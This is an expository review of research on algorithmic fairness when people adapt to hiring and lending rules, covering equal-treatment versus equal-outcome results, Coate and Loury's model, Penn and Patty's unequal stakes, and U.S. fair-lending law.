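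The other way is trial and error. Suppose β is 0.05 in both groups, as in the second row of the worked case. After applying the first rule, the company finds that the base rate has risen to 65% in group A and 55% in group D. Three points per unit raised group D's base rate by 15 percentage points, so five points should raise it by 25. The company changes the award for group D to five points, and both groups reach 65%. It doesn't need to know separately how hard it is to contribute and how much contributing raises skill, because the rise in the base rate reflects both. The company still learns a causal effect, but from an experiment instead of a model.

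Such experiments require the company to measure skill among the people it rejects as well as those it hires, and to wait for each population to settle. The people in the experiment also bear the consequences of bad rules. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) argues that a lender would have to use rules it expects to fail to measure long-term harm to a protected group, which the paper considers ethically indefensible and incompatible with fair-lending regulation. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) observes that methods that account for the effects of decisions need either knowledge of those effects or exploration, which would, for example, require a judge to decide bail by tossing a coin.

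### Equal decisions, unequal outcomes

A company might find all this too demanding, equalise its decisions, and hope that outcomes will follow. Zhang and colleagues show that this can work or backfire. Acceptance may give people a leg-up, as when a first job provides experience, or it may reduce their motivation to stay qualified. They consider two groups that respond differently to decisions but whose equally qualified members look the same to the decision-maker. If the leg-up effect is stronger, both demographic parity and equality of opportunity narrow the long-run gap or leave it unchanged. If the loss of motivation is stronger, both criteria widen the gap or leave it unchanged. (These results assume that the population has a single long-run state.)

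The effect of a fairness constraint also depends on whether the firm anticipates how people will respond. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, 2025) ran simulations based on American credit-score statistics. People in the simulations could improve, manipulate their scores or do nothing. When a firm ignored these responses, a fairness constraint could equalise decision rates while weakening the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve. A firm that anticipated the responses could meet the same constraint and preserve that incentive.

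Zezulka and Genin studied a case where the decision itself changes the outcome. An employment office can offer training, but places are limited, so it must decide who gets them. The researchers used records of people who registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003, and tested policies for assigning places on 32,148 people from the German-speaking cantons. The outcome was long-term unemployment, meaning at least 12 further months without work, and it affected 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men. They estimated that the most effective courses reduced the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points on average, while some other programmes increased it.

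They simulated an office that predicts each person's risk, starts with those at highest risk, and assigns each to the most effective programme that still has a place. They then compared ordinary risk predictions with predictions constrained to satisfy equality of opportunity between women and men:

| Policy | Women in long-term unemployment | Men in long-term unemployment | Gap, in percentage points |
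|---|---|---|---|
| Actual policy in 2003 | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 |
| Ordinary predictions, existing places | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
| Equality of opportunity, existing places | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
| Ordinary predictions, five times the places | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
| Equality of opportunity, five times the places | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |

With five times as many places, assigning them using ordinary predictions reduced long-term unemployment by 8.5 points among women and 5.5 among men, so the gap narrowed by 3.0 points. When the predictions had to satisfy equality of opportunity, the reductions were 7.4 and 6.5 points, and the gap narrowed by only 0.9. The constraint made women's predicted risks more like men's, and therefore too low. The office then gave women and men roughly equal numbers of places in effective programmes, although women had the greater need.

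The widening from 3.9 to 4.1 points with existing places is too small to mean much, especially since Zezulka and Genin did not account for uncertainty in the estimated effects. The results with more places are more persuasive, and the gap was larger with constrained predictions in every version of the policy they tried. But nobody has put these policies into practice, and the results depend on the causal assumptions that the records include every factor that influenced both who received training and who found work, and that each programme remains as effective when more people attend. Zezulka and Genin could not have predicted the gap without estimating the effect of training on women and on men. Their simulation also leaves out one part of the hiring problem, because the unemployed people in it do not change their features to obtain a place.

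Palit and colleagues simulated a lending market in which people respond to the lender's decisions. It has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, whose starting circumstances come from American census data. Borrowers who repay a loan become wealthier. Members of a group apply more often after approvals, and also when the group is wealthier. The lender learns its policy by reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, and accounts for how its decisions affect who applies. The table shows averages over ten runs for four of the objectives they tested. "Relative growth" is the growth in men's average wealth divided by the growth in women's.

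| The lender's objective | Profit, in millions | Final wealth gap | Relative growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.7 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal true positive rates | 7.44 | 1,087 | 4.0 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal wealth | 4.91 | 46.5 | 1.05 |
| Profit, with a bonus for the poorer group's wealth | 1.27 | 3,082 | 0.10 |

When the lender was penalised for unequal true positive rates, it soon approved creditworthy men and women at nearly equal rates, and the penalty then had almost no effect. Men started out wealthier, applied more, and ended up with about four times as many loans per person. Women gradually stopped applying. The share of women who received a loan in a given period peaked at about 5% to 7% and then fell to 1.8%. Equality of opportunity compares only people who apply, so it left out the women who had stopped.

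A penalty for unequal wealth almost closed the gap, but reduced profit by about a third. Palit and colleagues conclude that long-term fairness has to be measured by outcomes, but an objective based on outcomes does not always narrow the gap. With a bonus for the poorer group's wealth, women's wealth grew about ten times as much as men's, and the final gap was the largest in the table. One objective based on decisions, which gave the lender a bonus for the lower of the two true positive rates, produced an average gap of only 208, although the gap's standard deviation across runs was 1,329.

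The simulation shows that equal decisions can leave groups with very different outcomes. It doesn't show that they usually will, because its designers chose how loans affect wealth and how approvals affect applications. In their model, a borrower who defaults is no poorer than before, which makes generous lending look safer for borrowers than it is. The simulated lender also had 1,000 training episodes to learn how people would respond, and its mistakes affected no real borrowers.

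## Can a rule close the gap and still treat both groups alike?

A company can equalise its decisions across groups and still leave outcomes unequal, or equalise outcomes by judging the groups differently. Somerstep and colleagues ask whether one policy can achieve both equality of responses (the same average outcome in each group) and equality of treatment (the same selection rates, error rates and predictive values). The answer depends on how hiring affects skill. Economists were modelling that effect long before computer scientists began studying fairness.

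### Workers who invest only if it pays

In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) describe a labour market in which each worker first decides whether to become qualified for a better job, for example by working hard at school. Becoming qualified is harder for some workers than for others. Employers can't see who is qualified, so they rely on a test and choose a minimum score for each group.

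Suppose the better job is worth w to a worker. A qualified worker gets it with a probability equal to the true positive rate (TPR), and an unqualified worker with a probability equal to the false positive rate (FPR). Becoming qualified is therefore worth w × (TPR − FPR), and a worker does it if her cost is no higher than that. If G_g(c) is the share of group g whose cost is at most c, then

qualified share of group g = G_g(w × (TPR − FPR))

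Suppose the job is worth 10, and employers hire 80% of qualified workers and 20% of unqualified ones. Qualifying raises a worker's chance of being hired by 60 percentage points, so it is worth 6. If the cost of qualifying is spread evenly between 0 and 10 in group A, and between 0 and 15 in group D, then 60% of group A and 40% of group D qualify. The incentive to qualify disappears when the minimum score is so low that everybody gets the job, or so high that nobody does.

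In this model, qualification causes test scores, as in the signal model, but the hiring rule still makes people more qualified. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) extends the model to many features and describes the decision to invest as an intervention on the outcome itself, which then changes the features. Workers can raise their scores only by investing, so the model assumes no gaming.

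Coate and Loury focused mainly on groups with identical costs, because employers' beliefs alone can create a gap between them. Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the job is worth 0.9. Qualified workers pass the test 70% of the time, and unqualified workers fail it 80% of the time. All other results are unclear. An employer loses three times as much by hiring an unqualified worker as she gains by hiring a qualified one, so she hires only people who are at least 75% likely to be qualified.

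If employers reject a group's unclear results, 63% of the group becomes qualified. Fewer than 75% of the people with unclear results are then qualified, so employers are right to reject them. If employers accept the unclear results, 72% of the group becomes qualified, and employers are right to accept them. Two identical groups can therefore stay at 63% and 72% indefinitely, and employers' experience will keep confirming their beliefs.

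Holding both groups to the same standard would close this gap, since everyone would have the same reason to invest. Coate and Loury point out that a regulator could enforce this only by seeing everything the employer sees. They therefore study a requirement of equal hiring rates, which is easier to check. Suppose group D makes up 5% of workers and 63% of its members are qualified before the requirement. The cheapest way for employers to comply is to hire some members of group D who failed the test, which makes qualifying less worthwhile for that group. In the example, employers end up hiring 78% of each group. Only 28% of group D is then qualified, compared with 72% of group A, so the gap widens from 9 percentage points to 44.

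Requiring equal hiring rates does not always backfire. As a rough rule, Coate and Loury expect it to eliminate such stereotypes if the test is a weak indicator of who is qualified, or if the average worker would not find it worthwhile to become qualified even under the best incentives.

A real difference in costs is harder to overcome. Equal error rates make qualifying worth the same to both groups, so in the first example 60% of group A and 40% of group D qualify. Even a perfect test would leave a gap because, as Liu and colleagues note, each group would reach the highest rate its own costs allow, which is 100% in group A and 67% in group D. Somerstep and colleagues prove that if group D's costs are higher throughout, and some workers' costs exceed any possible reward, equality of treatment is possible only when nobody in either group is qualified.

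### One skill and one threshold

This result might depend on workers having only two options, so Somerstep and colleagues also study a market where skill is a matter of degree. A worker with skill s is productive with probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is 50% at s = 0 and rises with skill. The company interviews her and hires her if her score reaches her group's threshold. Scores depend on whether a worker is productive, but not on her group. Before the interview, she can raise her skill to s′ at a cost of (c/2)(s′ − s)².

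Their Theorem 3.2 assumes that c is large enough for each worker to have one clear best choice, and that group D has exactly one disadvantage. Either its workers start with lower skills, or they start with the same skills but have a higher c. The theorem then states that:

- a group-blind rule, with the same threshold for both groups, cannot equalise outcomes;
- a rule with equal false positive and false negative rates must be group-blind.

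To see why the first part holds, suppose the job is worth 10 and the company hires 70% of productive workers and 30% of unproductive ones in both groups. Being productive is then worth 4, so a worker chooses s′ to maximise 4σ(s′) − (c/2)(s′ − s)².

| Worker | Starting skill | c | Skill afterwards | Chance of being productive, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 1 | 0.84 | 50%, 70% |
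| Group D, lower starting skill | −1 | 1 | 0 | 27%, 50% |
| Group D, higher costs | 0 | 2 | 0.47 | 50%, 62% |

The worker who starts behind catches up a little, but a common rule cannot move her past or level with someone who started ahead and faces the same costs. The worker with higher costs starts level and falls behind. (If the company hired everybody or nobody, groups that started level would stay level, but no one would have a reason to improve.)

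Given whether someone is productive, their interview score does not depend on their group. The same threshold therefore produces the same error rates in both groups, and raising it for one group lowers that group's true and false positive rates. Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, find the same link between equal thresholds and equal error rates in a model where people choose whether to commit crimes. Applying one threshold to the evidence against everyone equalises error rates, deters each group equally and minimises total crime. Crime rates still generally differ, because some groups have worse alternatives to crime.

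The company can set only one threshold for each group, and that threshold determines whom it hires, which mistakes it makes and how strongly workers want to improve. To bring the second worker in the table up to a skill of 0.84, the company would have to make being productive worth about 8.75 to her. To do so, it would need to hire productive members of group D about 88 percentage points more often than unproductive ones, compared with 40 points in group A. The company could therefore equalise outcomes for these two workers only by making the groups' error rates unequal.

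### Adding a skill that nobody can change

Somerstep and colleagues next give each worker several skills, x, and let the company choose a set of skill weights, θ_g, for each group g. A worker's *score* is θ_g·x, the sum of each skill times its weight, and the company hires her with probability σ(θ_g·x). A second set of weights, β, describes how skills affect productivity and is the same for everyone. A worker is productive with probability σ(β·x), where β·x is her *outcome index* (this section's term).

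Workers can change some skills but not others. Raising a skill by *a* units costs (c_g/2)a², so, as with contributions earlier, a worker raises a changeable skill with weight θ by θ/c_g. Everyone in a group therefore raises a given skill by the same amount, and nobody spends effort on an unchangeable skill, whatever its weight.

If the score and the outcome index have the same joint distribution in both groups after adaptation, so do decisions and outcomes, and the company has achieved both its goals. Somerstep and colleagues assume that skills are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The score and the index are then jointly normal, so two means, two variances and a covariance fully determine their joint distribution. The variance of the outcome index is already equal across groups, because adaptation shifts everyone in a group by the same amount. The rule must therefore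 match the other four quantities, which are both means, the variance of the score and the covariance. In the table, μ_g is the vector of group g's average starting skills, and the subscript m marks the changeable skills.

| What must match | Value in group g |
|---|---|
| Average outcome index | β·μ_g + (β_m·θ_g,m)/c_g |
| Average score | θ_g·μ_g + (θ_g,m·θ_g,m)/c_g |
| Variance of the score | θ_g·θ_g |
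| Covariance of score and outcome index | β·θ_g |

Suppose costs are equal, with c = 1, but group D starts behind. The first row requires the changeable skills to have more outcome-relevant weight in group D:

β_m·θ_D,m − β_m·θ_A,m = β·μ_A − β·μ_D

The right-hand side is the initial gap. On its own, this extra weight would make the score more closely tied to productivity in group D than in group A, which violates the last row. The company can restore the balance only with the unchangeable skills (subscript u), by giving them more weight in group A:

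β_u·θ_A,u − β_u·θ_D,u = β·μ_A − β·μ_D

The conditions in the paper's appendix contain the same two equations. They also imply that the four rows could not all match if workers could change every skill. The last row would make β·θ equal in the two groups, so both would improve by the same amount and the initial gap would remain. Matching all four rows is sufficient for equality of treatment but may not be required for it, so this does not prove that unchangeable skills are necessary.

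For example, suppose productivity depends equally on programming, which applicants can improve, and memory, which they can't. Both groups have an average memory of 0, but group D starts one unit behind in programming.

| | Group A | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Average programming before | −1 | −2 |
| Weights on programming and memory | 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 |
| Gain in programming | 1 | 2 |
| Average programming after | 0 | 0 |
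| Average score after | 0 | 0 |
| Variance of the score | 1 + 4 = 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Covariance of score and outcome index | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Share productive, before and after | 32%, 50% | 18%, 50% |

The company now hires half of each group, and about 66% of its hires from each are productive. Both groups have improved. If the company ignored memory and kept only the programming weights, the groups would still end up equally productive, because nobody can change her memory and so the weights on it don't affect anyone's skills. But those weights correct the company's errors. Without them, about 61% of the people hired from group D would be productive, compared with 58% from group A.

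The same approach works when the groups start at the same level but improving is harder for one of them. If it is twice as hard for group D, changeable skills need twice the outcome-relevant weight in group D that they have in group A, and the unchangeable skills again make up the difference.

### How many such rules exist?

Rules like this exist under fairly general conditions (Theorem 3.7). The theorem still assumes that skills are normally distributed and costs are quadratic, and it adds the assumption that a separate action improves each changeable skill. Group D must either start with lower skills (as measured by the outcome index) and face equal costs, or start with equal skills and face higher costs. A technical condition excludes cases where the groups' average skills align with β in a way that makes the equations inconsistent or redundant.

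If there are d_m changeable and d_u unchangeable skills, the theorem guarantees a set of suitable weights with d_m − 2 dimensions for the changeable skills and another with d_u − 2 dimensions for the unchangeable ones. Each set is a *stratified manifold*, a shape made up of smooth pieces. With five skills of each kind, the company chooses 20 weights and can vary them in at least six independent directions without losing either kind of equality. It can use this freedom to look for the most accurate rule.

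This count is conservative. Four conditions on 20 weights would normally leave 16 dimensions, but for simplicity the proof imposes some of them separately on changeable and unchangeable skills, which is stricter. The two-skill example achieves both kinds of equality without meeting these stricter conditions, as its squared weight on programming is 1 in group A and 4 in group D. With four weights and four conditions, the example has just one solution.

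A corollary extends the theorem to a company that sees only noisy interview results for each skill. The number of dimensions still grows in proportion to the number of skills.

The possible and impossible cases differ in what workers want as well as in the number of skills. Theorem 3.2 concerns workers who want to be hired, whereas the workers in Theorem 3.7 want a higher score for its own sake. Under Theorem 3.7, an applicant who was already almost certain of the job would keep studying as hard as anyone else, so the company can strengthen everyone's incentive by scaling up its weights. In a real labour market, that incentive would fade as the chance of being hired approached 100%. Extra skills still matter in the second model, because the four conditions cannot all hold with a single changeable skill.

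### Finding a rule from data

A company rarely has equations this simple, so Somerstep and colleagues propose an algorithm. It starts with a sample of people before they adapt and a model of how they respond. For any candidate rule, it uses the model to predict how each person will adapt, then computes her chances of being productive and of being hired. It then compares the groups on the three shares that determine both kinds of equality: those who are productive, those who are hired, and those who are both.

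The algorithm is also a reduction, because it turns this constrained problem into a series of unconstrained ones. It sets a price on each kind of inequality and repeats three steps:

1. Find the rule that minimises prediction error after adaptation plus the total price of its inequalities.
2. Raise the price of any inequality that exceeds a small tolerance, and lower the others.
3. Stop when neither a different rule nor different prices would change the total by more than a chosen amount.

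Somerstep and colleagues prove that the method converges if the company may choose at random among the rules the method finds along the way. Without randomness, the constraints can have a shape for which no set of penalties for violating them leads to the best fair rule. They also bound the inequality that remains when the company applies its policy to new people. The part due to sampling shrinks with the square root of the smaller group's sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many people from that group.

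The researchers tested the algorithm on simulated workers with ten equally important skills. Average skill was 0.5 in group A and 0.1 in group D, and improving was two and a half times as hard for group D. About 92% of group A and 61% of group D were productive before anyone adapted. The algorithm learned from 500 workers, and the researchers evaluated its rule on another 500.

The rule removed nearly all inequality among the training workers. Some inequality remained among the new workers, which the researchers attribute to sampling error. The rule came close to satisfying separation and sufficiency together, and it brought the groups' productivity and error rates closer together. The experiment used the simpler version without random choice, so the convergence proof does not cover it. It also used only one random training set and one random test set, which gives little idea of how much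 the results would vary.

Somerstep and colleagues compared their rule with four policies that each equalise one fairness measure on the original population. These are weak comparisons, since a policy that is fair on that population can become unfair once people respond to it. A harder test would have been a policy that anticipated adaptation but equalised only error rates. The researchers also do not list which of the ten skills workers could change, so it is hard to tell how much the result depends on the unchangeable ones.

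On old data, a fairer rule usually loses a company money, but Valdrighi and colleagues show that this can reverse after deployment. They consider a lender that chooses a separate threshold for each group, after which loans and repayments change people's credit scores. They first measure fairness by how badly the worse-off group fares. Suppose the lender would just break even on some disadvantaged borrowers, and accepting them makes them less costly to serve in future than rejecting them would. If the lender then gives fairness too little weight, a fairer policy would have been at least as good for both the lender and the borrowers, and better for one of them. But if the lender's loss counts only prediction errors, the lender may also gain because borrowers have become *less* qualified.

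### What the company must already know

The company has to supply the algorithm's assumptions about how people respond, which are β, the list of changeable skills and each group's costs. A mistake in any of these can leave a gap even when the company calculates that there is none. In the two-skill example, outcomes would still be equal if programming had only half the assumed effect on productivity, but only because the groups differed in nothing else. If group D had started one unit behind in memory, the company would have needed to raise group D's programming by one unit more than group A's, and with half the assumed effect that would have closed only half of the gap.

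Even with a correct model, the algorithm's first step may be hard because it needs an *oracle*, a procedure that always finds the best rule for the current penalties. Somerstep and colleagues call this a strong assumption and limit their method to settings where such a procedure exists. Hardt and colleagues proved that strategic classification is NP-hard for general costs, which suggests that many realistic settings may not have one.

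Theorem 3.7 also covers only one disadvantage at a time, although people who start with fewer skills often find it harder to acquire more. The simulation included both disadvantages, and the algorithm still found a rule that nearly equalised outcomes among the workers it was trained on. This supports the researchers' view that the restriction just makes the proof easier, but we cannot tell from one set of numbers how often such rules exist.

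### The same error rates, but different weights

The rules in Theorem 3.7 treat the groups alike only on average. In the two-skill example, two applicants who have both reached a programming skill of 1 and have a memory of −1 are equally likely to be productive, with a 50% chance each. But the applicant from group A scores 1 − 2 = −1 and has a 27% chance of being hired, while the applicant from group D scores 2 − 1 = 1 and has a 73% chance. If both applicants instead have good memories and weak programming skills, the one from group A has the advantage. These differences cancel out across the groups, which is why selection and error rates match.

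Each member of group D also has to make more effort, equivalent to 2 points of score compared with 0.5 in group A, because the company rewards programming twice as much in group D. Members of group A depend more on a trait they cannot change.

Somerstep and colleagues suggest their approach is especially attractive where unequal treatment is illegal, and give the example of hiring more women in technology while treating men and women fairly. Their definition of fair treatment covers selection and error rates, but the law may also cover the scoring itself. The U.S. Code's *Title 42* (2011) forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, use different cutoffs or otherwise change the results because of an applicant's race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This provision appears to prohibit giving a man's test results different weights from a woman's. A company could more easily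 defend such weights for groups the provision does not name, such as applicants from different regions.

*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* argues that reforms of this kind implicitly rely on treating groups differently. It proposes making the different treatment explicit by equalising the classifier's error rates across groups and then changing what the same decision is worth to each group.

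## Can the gap be closed by changing what a decision is worth?

In Coate and Loury's labour market, equal error rates make qualifying worth the same to everyone, so a group with higher costs stays behind. This result assumes the value of the job is fixed. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (April 2026), Elizabeth Maggie Penn and John Patty let the decision-maker change it. They call the net benefit of a favourable decision its *stakes*. An employer can alter the stakes through pay, a tax authority through the size of a fine, and a court through the length of a sentence. The groups' costs and the accuracy of the evidence about them stay the same.

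### From stakes to a base rate

In Coate and Loury's model, the highest cost worth paying to become qualified is the value of the job times the difference between the true and false positive rates (TPR − FPR). Penn and Patty use the same condition but let each group have its own stakes, r_g. If H_g(c) is the share of group g whose cost is at most c, then

base rate of group g = H_g(r_g × (TPR − FPR))

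In the model, the cost of qualifying can also be negative for people who would qualify even without a reward, perhaps because they enjoy the training. If the stakes are zero, only these people qualify.

### Equal error rates first, then unequal stakes

Penn and Patty's method has two stages, and in the first the decision-maker equalises error rates across the groups. Suppose 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants from group A pass the company's test, compared with 75% and 25% in group D. The company can remove this difference by making its decisions about group A less accurate. If it reverses the result of one group A applicant in twelve, chosen at random, it hires 75% of qualified and 25% of unqualified applicants from both groups. This wastes information. It also weakens group A's incentive to qualify, because qualifying now raises an applicant's chance of a job by 50 percentage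 points instead of 60.

In the second stage, the decision-maker sets each group's stakes so that the base rates match. In Penn and Patty's first example, costs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but they average 0 in group A and 1 in group D. With the error rates above, different stakes have these effects:

| Stakes (A, D) | Highest cost worth paying (A, D) | Base rates (A, D) | Share of hires who are qualified (A, D) |
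|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 50%, 16% | 75%, 36% |
| 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 84%, 50% | 94%, 75% |
| 0, 2 | 0, 1 | 50%, 50% | 75%, 75% |
| 2, 4 | 1, 2 | 84%, 84% | 94%, 94% |

The third row shows Penn and Patty's solution. Error rates, base rates and predictive values are the same in both groups, so the company achieves equality of responses and equality of treatment. But a favourable decision is worth nothing to group A. Compared with setting the stakes at 2 for everyone, group A's base rate falls from 84% to 50% and group D gains nothing.

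This solution still satisfies a condition Penn and Patty call *aligned incentives*, under which the rule must not push any group's base rate below what it would be without a reward. The condition does not compare the new policy with the one it replaces, so it permits a good deal of levelling down.

Penn and Patty set group A's stakes to zero to simplify their proof, but they note in their appendix that any positive value works if group D's stakes are adjusted to match. In this example, group D's stakes must be 2 higher than group A's, because its average cost is 1 higher and qualifying raises the chance of a job by only 50 percentage points. Stakes of 2 for group A and 4 for group D therefore give both groups a base rate of 84%. If the groups are equally large and the stakes are money the company pays to everyone it hires, this costs an average of about 2 per applicant, compared with 0.5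 for stakes of 0 and 2.

Their Theorem 1 states that, for any two groups, some rule and some pair of stakes give equal error rates and equal predictive values while keeping incentives aligned. The rule must be *informative*, meaning it accepts qualified people more often than unqualified ones. The theorem needs an exception for one extreme case. If everyone in group A would qualify without a reward, and group D's costs have no upper limit, no finite stakes can raise group D's qualification rate to match group A's.

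### When the same stakes are enough

A decision-maker may want the same decision to carry the same consequences for both groups, a condition Penn and Patty call *equal stakes*. Their Corollary 2 gives the conditions under which equal stakes are compatible with equal error rates and equal predictive values. All three cannot hold together if group D's costs are higher throughout, meaning that at every cost level, fewer members of group D than of group A have costs at or below that level. In the example above, group D does worse than group A under any common stakes.

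If neither group has higher costs throughout, the curves H_A and H_D cross. Both groups have the same base rate when the stakes make qualifying worthwhile up to the cost at which the curves cross. Suppose group A's costs still average 0 but now have a standard deviation of 2, while group D's are unchanged. The curves cross at a cost of 2, and common stakes of 4 lead 84% of each group to qualify, up from 50% of group A and 16% of group D without a reward. Group D can catch up because most of its members face moderate costs, whereas some members of group A face very high ones.

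The crossing point must not be negative. If group D's average cost were −1 instead of 1, it would be the better-off group, and the curves would cross at −2. To equalise base rates with common stakes, the company would have to set them at −4, which would penalise people for being hired. Only 16% of each group would then qualify, compared with 84% of group D and 50% of the other group if the company offered no incentive at all.

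Penn and Patty stress that these favourable cases are not coincidences, since a small change in either group's costs moves the crossing point without removing it. But the company still has to find that point. In the favourable example, common stakes of 2 would leave group D 19 percentage points behind, and stakes of 6 would put it 4 points ahead.

### What the company must still know

To choose the stakes, the company needs to know how each group's costs are distributed, but it can learn little about this from records of its current policy. Suppose it now offers stakes of 2 to everyone and finds that half of group D is qualified. This is equally consistent with an average cost of 1 and a standard deviation of either 1 or 2. If the company raises group D's stakes to 4, the base rate rises to 84% if the standard deviation is 1, but only to 69% if it is 2. In the latter case, the company would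 need to offer stakes of 6 to reach 84%.

The model also assumes, as Coate and Loury's does, that nobody can raise her score without becoming qualified. This is a causal assumption, and better data on costs would not test it. Penn and Patty state it and say it distinguishes their work from models of gaming, in which base rates never change. They also limit the model to choices people can still make, such as whether to pay taxes, and exclude past convictions and medical diagnoses.

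Suppose the assumption is wrong, and people with positive costs respond by taking a course that teaches them to pass the test as often as qualified applicants do, without making them qualified. The company sets stakes of 2 for group A and 4 for group D, and the higher stakes lead more of group D to take the course, so 84% of each group performs like qualified applicants. The company hires 67% of each group, as it expected. But the base rates are still 50% in group A and 16% in group D, so only 56% of the people it hires from group A are qualified, and 18% of those from group D.

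### Is it fair to attach different consequences to the same decision?

The theorem concerns only the difference between two consequences, so it applies equally to rewards and penalties. A decision-maker can create stakes of 4 by paying 4 to people it accepts or by fining people it rejects the same amount. People will behave the same way under both, but their welfare will differ. Suppose the stakes are 4 for group D and 2 for the other group, and compare two people with the same rank in their groups' cost distributions, where the member of group D has a cost 1 higher. She can expect to be 0.5 better off than her counterpart if the stakes are rewards, but 1.5 worse off if they are penalties. A tax authority could therefore satisfy the theorem by fining a disadvantaged group twice as much as everyone else. Penn and Patty leave open how rewards and penalties should be structured and do not recommend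 unequal stakes for any particular use.

They mention means-tested benefits and income-scaled penalties as familiar cases in which the same decision has different consequences for different people. These precedents are imperfect because they depend on a person's income, not her group. A fixed fine also hurts a poor driver more than a rich one, so scaling it to income may make the stakes more equal, if we measure them by how much they matter to each person.

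*Algorithmic Reparation* (Davis, Williams and Yang, 2021) defends unequal treatment much more broadly. It argues that treating everyone alike in an unequal society reproduces the inequality, and that algorithms should direct resources to people who have been systematically denied them. One of its examples is a recruitment tool that Amazon began developing in 2014 and eventually abandoned. The tool ignored gender, but it had learned from ten years of mostly male hiring and marked applicants down for signs that they were women, such as a degree from a women's college. The paper proposes that such a tool should instead take account of gender and raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants. For criminal courts, it suggests that Black defendants should need a higher risk score to count as high-risk.

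These proposals change who receives a favourable decision, whereas Penn and Patty change what the decision is worth. The justification also differs. Davis and colleagues value the redistribution itself, partly because seeing more women in technology would make such careers seem normal, which is a reason to hire more women even if nobody's skills change. Whether higher scores would also encourage more women to acquire the skills is a causal question, and Coate and Loury's example of equal hiring rates shows that easier acceptance can discourage people from acquiring skills. In *The Injustice of Fairness*, Davis and Williams (2026) again argue for replacing fairness with repair and redress.

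Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, would rather reduce the inequality that feeds into a decision, or the harm that follows from an unfavourable one. His main example is jailing defendants before trial. Better access to education, welfare and housing could narrow the difference in crime rates between Black and white Americans. Courts could also detain fewer people regardless of risk, or respond to high risk with support. In Penn and Patty's terms, reducing the inequality changes the groups' costs, and reducing the harm lowers the stakes for everybody.

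Lowering the stakes makes a gap less harmful but does not necessarily shrink it. In the first example, cutting everyone's stakes from 2 to 0 leaves the groups 34 percentage points apart and lowers both base rates. How far the base rates fall depends on how strongly people respond to the stakes. Green reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and observed no increase in reoffending. This suggests that the lost incentive was small there, although other things may have changed at the same time.

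The moral case for identical treatment is that two people who did the same thing and received the same decision should face the same consequences. Group membership is also a crude guide to how hard something is for an individual. In the first example, if we pick one person at random from each group, the member of group A has the higher cost about 24% of the time, but would still be offered the lower stakes. The decision-maker can't easily correct this because it doesn't observe individual costs. But Corollary 2 shows that when one group's costs are higher throughout, equal stakes and equal error rates guarantee unequal outcomes.

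Two doctrines in American law correspond to the two sides. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race. *Disparate impact* means applying a neutral rule that affects one group disproportionately. In Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), the Supreme Court held that employers may have to justify such a rule. Penn and Patty suggest that their corollary identifies when equal stakes will have a disparate impact, but they do not claim that unequal stakes would be the right remedy.

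For lenders, federal policy has recently moved towards identical treatment. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination by race, sex and several other traits in any part of a credit transaction, which would seem to rule out a lower interest rate for one racial group. It makes an exception for *special purpose credit programmes*, which serve people who would otherwise probably be denied credit or get worse terms. These programmes could require borrowers to share a trait such as race or sex, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, tightened the exception in April 2026. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who can join a programme, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) also states that the Act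 does not authorise disparate-impact claims.

In August, the administration issued guidance forbidding these programmes, but some banks had already closed theirs, according to Place (2026) in *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban*. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a lawsuit challenging the CFPB's rule, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

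### Subsidies

A decision-maker could also leave the stakes equal and subsidise group D's costs. In the first example, a subsidy of 1 for everyone in group D who qualifies would make the two groups' costs identical. Common stakes of 2 would then give both groups a base rate of 84%. The subsidy would cost 0.84 per member of group D, compared with 1.34 for raising the group's stakes from 2 to 4. It is cheaper because the company judges people imperfectly, so it must raise the stakes by 2 to make qualifying worth 1 more. Penn and Patty prefer to change the stakes because private costs may be impossible to observe or change. A company can pay tuition fees, but it can't easily compensate someone for a lack of time or a long journey to college.

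Liu and colleagues studied subsidies for real investment in a model where employers keep adjusting their rule as the population changes. They prove that lower costs create a new long-run state in which more of the subsidised group is qualified, even if no rule can judge applicants perfectly. But that state may be unstable, so a small disturbance could move the population away from it. If both groups face a single rule, the subsidy may also harm group A, because employers may switch to a rule that suits group D better.

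A subsidy for gaming can harm the people who receive it. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, consider candidates who can raise their scores, for example through test preparation, without becoming better qualified. In their main example, a college must use one score threshold for everybody. The two groups, A and D, are equally large, and original scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Candidates are qualified if their original score is at least 0.4 in group A or 0.3 in group D, where the lower figure allows for disadvantages that depress scores. Acceptance is worth 1 to each candidate, and raising a score costs more in group D.

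| | Without a subsidy | With a subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold the college chooses | 0.398 | 0.546 |
| Share of costs that group D pays | 100% | 55.8% |
| Mistakes about group A | Accepts unqualified candidates who start between 0.272 and 0.4 | None |
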